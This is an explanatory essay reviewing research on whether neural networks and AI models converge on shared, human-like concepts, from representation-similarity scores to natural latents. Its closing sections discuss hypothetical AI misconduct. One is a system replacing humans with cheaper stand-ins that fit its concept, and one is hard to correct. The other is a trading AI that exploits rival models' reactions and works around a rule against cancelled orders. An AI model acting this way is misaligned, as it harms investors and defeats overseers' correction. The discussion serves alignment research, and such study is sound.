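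A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. One network's numbers mean nothing to another, so researchers usually compare how the networks relate inputs to one another. Suppose they have n pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the k other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

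(number of neighbours in both lists) / k,

averaged over all the pictures. It is 1 if the models agree completely and about k/n if they have nothing in common.

Other scores use every pair of inputs at once. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between inputs in one model with those in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) mainly compares the broad directions in which the representations vary. None of these scores identifies the concepts that two models share, and a high score could come merely from both models grouping photographs by background.

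Researchers look for a particular concept with a probe, a simple formula meant to calculate the concept from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers also have to know what to look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) mention that probes for the board in the game Othello gave different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

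Another approach is to translate one model's representations into another's and test the translation on new inputs. Success is weaker evidence that the representations are similar when the translation is very flexible, because a flexible translation may match representations that differ substantially. Even a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, has more than eight million adjustable numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

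Tests of generalization measure behaviour instead. Researchers teach a model a new task from a few examples and see how it handles other cases. These tests come closest to the question about the 1940 records, though a model might have a concept and fail to apply it to the new task.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It resembles the convergence part of Wentworth's hypothesis, but it concerns whole representations rather than particular summaries.

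Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better matched a vision model more closely in which items they represented as similar, although they had learned only from text and the vision model only from images.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With the original 1,024 items and k = 10, one pair of models scored 0.135, meaning they shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million items to draw neighbours from, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour in every twelve lists of ten. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

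The size of the collection affects how often the models agree. If a small collection contains only one other car, both models will choose it as the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car. Among millions of items, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1 per cent of the collection, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size. The models share a coarse-graining of the pictures into broad categories, but they often disagree about which items within a category are most similar.

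They also checked whether agreement keeps rising as language models improve. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues found. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Some of the earlier trend came from the scores themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the length of the representations even when they are unrelated. If two networks represent each of n inputs by d independent random numbers, CKA comes out at about

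d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers for each, two networks with nothing in common would score 0.5. Real representations vary mostly in fewer directions, which reduces the effect, but larger models still tend to get higher scores. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

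To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the analysis many times. They counted only agreement above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. The correlation between CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between inputs.

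Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already 1 per cent of the collection, so this "local" agreement is agreement about broad categories. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier comparison of local and global scores changed both the scale and the kind of agreement. They found that models converge at both scales on which inputs are related, and that the trend flattens as the test requires closer agreement about distances. These findings are compatible. Vision and language models increasingly agree about how the world divides into broad groups, but agree much less about exact distances or the closest matches in a large collection.

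Longer captions do not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the level between good vision models, while RSA, which depends on the full pattern of distances, was only 51 to 58 per cent. RSA within single categories of object reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models, so the models do share some detail.

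### Translating between models

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between models' embeddings (representations of whole inputs) without any matched pairs. Methods of this kind learn a translation in each direction and require that a round trip return each embedding to its starting point. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes. Koepke and colleagues caution that the evidence cited for convergence between representations of images and text comes from restricted settings, such as collections with only a hundred categories.

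*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions that steer the output of vision and language models. Each direction is the change in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce a particular word or, for an image classifier, a particular class name. Most of the structure of these directions matches across the two kinds of model after a single rotation, which the study fitted using only some of the words.

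In one test, researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's representation of one region of an image. The second model, which handles both images and text, then reported a different object in that region. The direction therefore affects behaviour, which an ordinary probe does not establish. But people chose the class names, and the second model had already learned to describe images in words, so both models had been taught human categories.

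Agreement can also come from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Among the trained models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on problems the models got wrong. The study concludes that the models perceive text in similar ways but reason about it differently. These figures need some caution because a network's size can inflate CKA.

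Shared data are another possible cause, as with AI weather models. Nearly all language models are trained on text that people wrote, so they could agree closely because they learned the same human descriptions.

### Comparing models with people

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements from AI models, covering 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, whose only information about the objects came from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

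Du and colleagues could predict the models' choices well by giving each object just 66 numbers, even though there are about a billion possible sets of three objects. Many of the numbers had a clear meaning, such as how animal-like an object is. Du and colleagues say the resulting arrangement of objects is similar but not identical to the human one. It also matched activity patterns in several brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. These results are good evidence that a fairly small set of numbers can describe how models and people compare everyday objects.

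People don't always agree about which of three things is the odd one out, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this limit at about 68 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The language model it tested, LLaMA3-70B, fell short of the limit and differed from people particularly on visual features. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more positive, reporting that the similarities between vision and language models reflect subtle distinctions that people also make.

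Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. They asked whether a model agreed with a person as well as two people agreed with each other:

| Kind of question | Example | Comparisons with no detectable shortfall |
|---|---|---|
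| General | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How much do you experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues found no clear overall effect of whether a word was abstract, like "justice", or concrete, like "flower". The kind of question mattered more. A model could rate how pleasant a flower is much as people do and still misjudge how much people experience it by smell.

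GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on questions related to sight. How closely a question was related to sight explained 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so images may not be the only reason for the improvement. All four models are now several generations old.

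How closely a model matches people also depends on what researchers take a concept to be. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) turned nine theories of concepts into procedures for categorizing the same items and compared their results with human judgements. The procedures gave different results. For example, information theory treats forming a concept as compression. Grouping robins and penguins as birds saves memory but loses the fact that robins fly and penguins don't. The theory can measure how much detail a concept keeps, but it doesn't specify how concepts combine or support reasoning.

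### How far people agree with one another

People can have different concepts of the same thing. Marti, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) with 1,799 people in the United States. Each participant received one of ten animals or one of ten US politicians and compared it with the others, answering questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so careless answers can't explain most of the differences between people.

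Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort people into groups with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency. Each group counts as one version of the concept:

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of each concept among participants | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Chance that two people share a version | 14 to 70% | 13 to 33% |

People disagreed about some animals almost as much as about any politician, but agreed far more about other animals. In a second study, participants answered yes-or-no questions about features. Nearly everyone thought seals were slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals were graceful. This study found 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

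Another measure showed no significant difference between animals and politicians. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between participants in the first study averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for individual concepts. These figures are hard to interpret, because on questions with two possible answers, two randomly chosen members of a large group must agree at least about half the time on average.

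The chance of sharing a version limits how well a single concept in a model can match people. If fractions p₁, p₂, … of people hold the different versions, the chance that two random people share one is

p₁² + p₂² + ….

The share of people who hold the most common version of a concept is at least this sum and at most its square root. For the politician people agreed about most, that share is between 33 and 57 per cent, and for the animal they agreed about most, it is between 70 and 84 per cent. A model with only one concept of that politician would therefore differ from at least 43 per cent of people, however well it had learned. It could do better by learning several versions and who holds them.

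People seem largely unaware of this variation. On most questions, participants expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Planets are a much easier case because physicists know an excellent small summary of them. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities determine everything that happens next. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

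To see whether the model had learned this summary, Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task. They trained it on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which follows the law

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on a larger set of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

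That comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer, which received only positions. A planet's path depends on its sun's mass but hardly at all on its own, so the positions gave the model little information about the planet's mass, one of the numbers in the law. This doesn't explain why most of the formulas left out distance.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 invented tasks, in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. After training on each task, the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

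Their results for Othello suggest that such models instead learn only enough about the board to predict legal moves. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that represents games by their boards should treat those games alike. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board 0 or 1 and trained models on a small number of labelled games. On a scale where 1 means always giving the same label to games with the same board, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. When models reconstructed a board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal.

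### Kepler's summary and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from small errors.

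They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With only two, it has to calculate something like the force, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration comes from gravity. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continue along it. Probes found both kinds of model:

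| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that used ellipses also predicted more accurately, because an error in any one position matters less when there are 100 positions. Liu and colleagues still regard Newton's version as the deeper understanding and suggest that it would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not show this for their own model. Their evidence comes from probes, not from new tasks like those of Vafa and colleagues. Every sun in their simulations also had the same mass, so the force depended only on position.

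In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, the ellipse and the planet's position on it at a given time are together a natural latent. Both can be worked out from any long enough stretch of the orbit, and once they are known, an earlier stretch gives no further information about a later one. The law of gravity is the same for every orbit in the data, so it isn't a variable that different stretches could share. A model can therefore learn the natural latent of its training data and still lack the concept that people would want it to use on a new problem.

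The experiments with orbits also show that learners do not always use a good summary when one exists. Newton's variables were few and sufficient for perfect prediction, but the network's design and memory length affected whether it represented them.

### The comparison nobody has made in these studies

None of these studies tests whether models converge more in domains with good small summaries than in domains without them. Vafa and colleagues chose domains with a known compact state, and most of the work on vision and language uses everyday pictures and captions. Marti and colleagues compared two domains, but they studied people rather than models, and they chose politicians because political views might affect the concepts, not because politicians lack a good summary.

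Simulated magnets would allow a direct test, because a cold magnet's overall direction is a natural latent, while a critical magnet's state has no short summary. Researchers could train networks of several designs on both kinds of magnet, showing some networks only the left half of each grid and others only the right. They would then measure how much the networks agree, use shuffling to correct the scores, and test translations between networks on new magnets. They would also measure agreement between untrained networks to see how much comes from design alone.

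If good summaries cause convergence, the networks should agree much more about the cold magnets than about the critical ones. The comparison would have to allow for the two halves sharing different amounts of information at each temperature, since networks can't agree about something only one of them could have learned. If networks trained on the same half agreed equally well at both temperatures, shared data and design would better explain their agreement.

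A similar test with language models could compare concepts from biology, finance and politics. Researchers would need to ask people the same questions, because a model that disagrees with someone about a politician may have learned another person's version of the concept.

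## What missing summaries imply for the hope that AI will share our concepts

Until researchers make such comparisons, the case for expecting AI models to share a particular concept rests mostly on argument. The hopeful version of that argument has six premises, and each is doubtful for some kind of system.

1. The world has small summaries. For most things people care about, a few numbers keep nearly all the information that helps with prediction. The state of a critical magnet has no such summary, and individual lives may not have one either.
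2. The summaries do not depend on who is looking. They are natural latents, or close to it, so any model that explains the same observations must contain them. Reflexive systems are a problem here, because forecasters in two identical towns can publish different forecasts and both be right.
3. Human concepts mostly match these summaries. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing them. But AlphaZero found useful chess concepts that people lacked, and people have different concepts of the same politician.
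4. Capable AI models will learn the same summaries and keep using them in unfamiliar situations. In chaotic systems, the best summary depends on how far ahead you want to predict, so models with different tasks may keep different variables. Opponents and inventions create cases where two concepts that had always agreed come apart.
5. People's values can be expressed in these concepts. Many of the words people use for what they value, such as "fair", describe politics and markets, where good summaries are least reliable.
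6. Models store the concepts in a form that researchers can recognise. This could fail even for a gas, because it depends on the model as well as the world.

If all six premises are true of a concept, an AI system will represent it in a form that people can find. But if each premise held for 90 per cent of human concepts, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53 per cent.

### When the guarantee lapses

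Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation of Alice's concept into Bob's model only when her concept is a natural latent. If it isn't, some possible Bob lacks the concept, but the real Bob may still have it. Two single flips of a coin have no natural latent, but two statisticians would probably both explain them by the coin's bias, because that is the simplest explanation and the one they learned as students.

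A missing natural latent removes one reason to expect agreement without giving a reason to expect disagreement. Agreement between two models then depends on things like their design and training data, and researchers have to measure it.

A small amount of noise can also destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives an example in which Alice sees a coin toss and Bob sees a copy of the result. The result is an exact natural latent. If an unrelated toss replaces Bob's copy 1 per cent of the time, no exact natural latent remains, although Alice's observation still gives 0.955 bits of information about Bob's. The approximate version of the theory still applies, because Bob's copy leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the original toss.

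A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they have no version that is robust to small disagreements. Adding one very unlikely possibility to a model, which they call a "tiny mixture", can completely change its natural latent.

For example, two hard drives might each hold a million random-looking bits. Alice is certain that they are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he allows a 0.1 per cent chance that one is a backup of the other. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

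Alice's natural latent is empty, because she thinks the drives have nothing in common. Bob's is either "unrelated" or "copies, with these contents". Given Bob's latent, the drives are independent. Someone who has read either drive knows the latent except for whether the other drive is a copy, an uncertainty of about 0.011 bits. But Bob's latent contains 1,000 bits on average, a thousandth of a million. Alice and Bob both have excellent natural latents and make almost the same predictions, yet nothing in Alice's model corresponds to Bob's latent.

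A person and a model could likewise agree on nearly every ordinary case and have very different concepts of what happens in a crisis.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial repair. It shows that if a latent is natural in a weighted mixture of several models whatever the weights are, it is also natural in each model separately. A harder version of the proof requires only that small changes in the weights don't affect the errors.

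Bob's latent passes the simpler test to within one bit, however likely he thinks a backup is, but Alice's empty latent fails badly once a backup becomes likely. A commenter applied the theorem to a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. If some market factor stays natural whichever model the firm trusts most, every model must take that factor into account. The factor would fail the test if one of the models produced random prices.

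Researchers could use this test to look for concepts that survive large changes in the odds. The test covers only the possibilities someone has thought to include, so it would not have helped doctors in 1940 anticipate ventilators.

### How much a shared concept has to lose

Two observers rarely see exactly the same thing, which limits how closely they can share a concept. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates the limit for a simple case in which Alice and Bob watch a room through different cameras. Each camera gives one number, and the two numbers follow bell curves with correlation ρ.

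The mediation error is still the information the cameras share once the concept is known, but the redundancy error is now what the second camera would add to someone's knowledge of the concept after they had seen the first. If the concept explains everything the cameras share, the redundancy error for at least one camera must be

½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more.

This approaches half a bit as the views become nearly identical. A concept that leaves some of the dependence unexplained can reduce the redundancy error, but there is a limit to how small both errors can be at once. The formulas give these values:

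| Correlation | Information the views share | Lowest achievable value of the larger error | Error as a share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.08 bits | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.18 bits | 15% |
| 0.999 | 4.48 bits | 0.21 bits | 5% |

The unavoidable error is a small part of what strongly related views share, but for weakly related views it is so large that a shared concept may hardly be worth having. This suggests that agreement worsens gradually as summaries get worse, with no sudden change from shared concepts to alien ones. The exact figures apply only to bell curves, and the *Introduction* to the same series warns that the real world does not fit them even approximately.

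### Three reasons to expect shared concepts anyway

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human concepts that nothing else would require them to learn. A game from *Abstractions are not Natural*, played on a board of 36 squares, helps explain why. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores for making the outer rim white and the sixteen middle squares black. A player alone on the board only needs concepts of its own regions. But a commenter pointed out that if both play on the same board, each must learn the other's regions to predict its moves.

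A commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* made a similar argument about values. An AI system that predicts people well will probably represent what they want, including things they struggle to put into words. In the same way, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

This argument is most convincing for models trained mainly to predict or imitate people. A model trained mainly to make a profit or win a game could come to rely on other variables. Even if it kept the human concept, it might use that concept only to predict people. Another commenter compared this to an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the same distinction between keeping track of what people mean by their words and having goals built on their concepts. An AI system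 needs such goals to pursue what people value.

Another reason for hope is that concepts become predictive when many people use them, as with borders and money. But that could change if AI systems took over most of the activity. If they did nearly all the trading, for example, knowing what human investors mean by a "cheap" share might not help much in predicting prices.

A more capable model could also use a finer description, such as the position of every border post and patrol. If "the border" is a natural latent, any finer description that explains the same dependence must still contain it. For a concept that isn't a natural latent, the finer description might contain nothing that matches the human version.

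It is also possible that little is lost, because people lack good summaries of the same systems. For instance, they disagree about marriage. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say a couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. And where people have no concept at all, an AI system has none to get wrong. For example, nobody will ask it to preserve the exact pattern of a critical magnet.

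But people constantly give instructions in words that lack a good summary. They manage because they can ask what someone meant or take a dispute to court, and because few people have the power to impose their reading on everyone else. A commenter asked whether two random people would have the same problem with each other if one had enough power. The answer was that they might, and that an AI system would probably differ from people more than people differ from one another. If so, vague words that cause little trouble between colleagues could be dangerous when the listener is much more capable than the speaker.

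A more capable model may also have a good summary where people have none. Erik and colleagues note that larger minds may track more detail than people can handle. If new patterns keep appearing in a system as the data grow, a model with more memory can use patterns that people must ignore. It might replace "a healthy economy" with a thousand numbers that predict much better. People would then struggle to check which combination of those numbers matched what they had meant by the phrase.

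### Observers, variables and data

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If one explores the world with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Goals also matter, as in the board game, and so does memory. A player with unlimited memory could store the right action for every square separately, without grouping the squares into regions.

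Wentworth replied that differences in senses matter less as systems become more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they built instruments to detect them and now find both concepts useful. He agreed that systems need to be in mostly the same environment, and accepted that his hypothesis would be wrong if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. In his view, a system could reason correctly without natural abstractions only by using enormous resources, such as exponentially more computing power or data.

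This is a good answer for temperature, which helps with almost any goal that involves a gas. It is weaker for concepts that serve only a few goals. The outer rim of the board, for example, matters only if one of the players cares about it.

Observers can also divide the same information differently. Erik and colleagues give the example of a spinning gear, where an observer can estimate both speed and temperature from any small patch. A system could instead track two mixtures of these, such as their sum and difference on some scale, without losing information. The current mathematics identifies all the redundant information together but doesn't determine how to divide it into separate concepts.

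For the gear, we have a reason to prefer the usual division into speed and temperature. If someone cools the gear without slowing it, its temperature changes and its speed does not, whereas both mixtures change. Keeping speed and temperature separate therefore makes it simpler for a model to predict the effects of actions. In social systems, we often can't change one variable alone like this. Rotating the axes on a map of Congress changes none of the map's predictions, and nobody can move a member along one axis to see what happens.

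Another concern is that most models share human data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and photographers point them at things they find interesting. Nothing would lead a model trained only on simulations of folding proteins to form a concept of a chair. Adding data from telescopes and microscopes would make the training data more varied, but people also chose what those instruments measure.

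This seriously weakens the evidence that the world alone produces shared concepts. It weakens the practical hope less, because a model that learns human concepts only from its data still shares them. But that agreement then depends on how developers train their models, and it could disappear if they rely more on trial and error or on machine-generated data.

### Information that nobody can extract

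Even if a model contains a concept, researchers may be unable to extract it, just as nobody can practically reverse the one-way functions that cryptographers use. For example, anyone can multiply two 300-digit primes, and the product determines both primes, but nobody knows how to recover them from it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent determines Alice's in this sense, and calculating Alice's from Bob's could be just as hard. Erik and colleagues point out that the usual hope is much stronger, because it assumes that researchers can translate between concepts fairly easily. They mention versions of information theory that account for limited computing power, but the results on natural latents do not yet use them.

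If a concept affects what a model does, the model has to compute it in limited time, and researchers with full access to the model can repeat every step. They may not recognise the concept, but extracting it can't be as hard as factoring a huge number. This argument doesn't cover concepts that a model's knowledge merely implies. A trading model might store enough information to work out whether a scheme would harm small investors, but never do so.

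### What fails if concepts are not shared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a very capable AI system would think in concepts entirely unlike ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if Yudkowsky is right, starting with an extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts is short enough to fit inside the system.

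Nobody could then align such a system fully with human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing inside it would match what our words mean. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside would find only rough correlations with our concepts, and these would break down in new situations. They might not be able to make the system corrigible, meaning accepting of correction, unless corrigibility were an unusually natural concept.

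Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in that world. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right on this point. He adds that the extreme case is a simplification, and that a translation would more likely exist but be very long, so developers would need great precision to build it into the system.

The evidence from particular systems suggests that natural abstraction works for some concepts and fails for others, although Wentworth treats it here as either basically working or basically failing. An AI system's concept of "price" might therefore match people's while its concept of "fair price" is quite different. Developers could then rely on the system to follow some instructions as intended but not others, and they might not know which.

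In his comment on the post, Yudkowsky takes a more graded view than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expects less agreement on concepts about what actions are possible, and least on those that depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because thinking takes them effort. A system with no similar experience might sort problems by which of its methods can solve them. Yudkowsky believes that human values and corrigibility depend heavily on the mind in this way. If so, the concepts that matter most for alignment may be among the least likely to be shared.

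He also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree mainly about a different problem, which is that training might not make a model pursue the right concept even if the model contains it. Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to do this either. According to *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth wants to look through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and then "retarget the search", which means changing what the system's planning process aims for. This can work only if the system contains such a target and researchers can recognise it.

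### An instruction to a trading system

Suppose an investment fund lets an AI system trade shares and tells it, "Do not manipulate the market." Some parts of this instruction rest on much firmer concepts than others:

| What the system has to judge | What it can go by | How well people and the system are likely to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders and trades took place | The exchange's records | Almost completely |
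| How the market as a whole moved | The prices of any large group of shares | Closely |
| How much an order moved the price | An estimate of the price without the order | Roughly, since nobody can observe that price |
| Whether a trader meant to mislead others | The trader's plans and the beliefs of other traders | Well in familiar cases, less well in new ones |
| Whether the influence was unfair | People's judgements and rules | Uncertain, since people disagree and rules change |

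If the fund sells a million shares and the price falls by 2 per cent, that alone doesn't show manipulation. The fund may have needed cash, or it may have wanted to frighten others into selling so that it could buy the shares back cheaply. The exchange's record of the sale could be the same in both cases.

A model trained on human text will learn the common tricks for manipulating markets, such as faking demand by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. It might learn to equate "manipulation" with frequent cancellation. That would be a poor rule, because many honest traders cancel most of their orders. It would also encourage the model to look for ways of moving prices without cancelling orders.

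Now suppose the system discovers that several rival AI models always buy after a certain pattern of small trades. It makes those trades, waits for the rivals to push up the price, then sells. Every trade is real, and the system has told no lies. Some people would call this manipulation, and others clever trading. Past cases may not settle which it is, just as medical records from before ventilators could not settle what counts as death.

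One possible test is whether the system would still make the trades if nobody else reacted to them. An ordinary buyer would, because other people's reactions usually make the shares more expensive. The scheme fails this test, but so does an investor who buys shares, publishes accurate research about the company and sells after the price rises, which many people consider acceptable. To tell the two apart, you need to know whether the other traders were misled about what the shares are worth, and nobody can measure that directly.

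The fund could therefore turn the firmer parts of its instruction into explicit limits, such as a maximum share of each day's trading and a ban on orders the system expects to cancel. Because these limits cover only known methods, the fund could also require a person to approve any plan that depends on how other traders will react.

Researchers could help enforce this by looking inside the model for its predictions of those reactions. These should be easier to find than a concept of manipulation, because a trading system needs them to make money. If researchers look for a concept of manipulation, they should test what they find on newly invented schemes, because a detector that has learned only familiar tricks would still do well on past cases.
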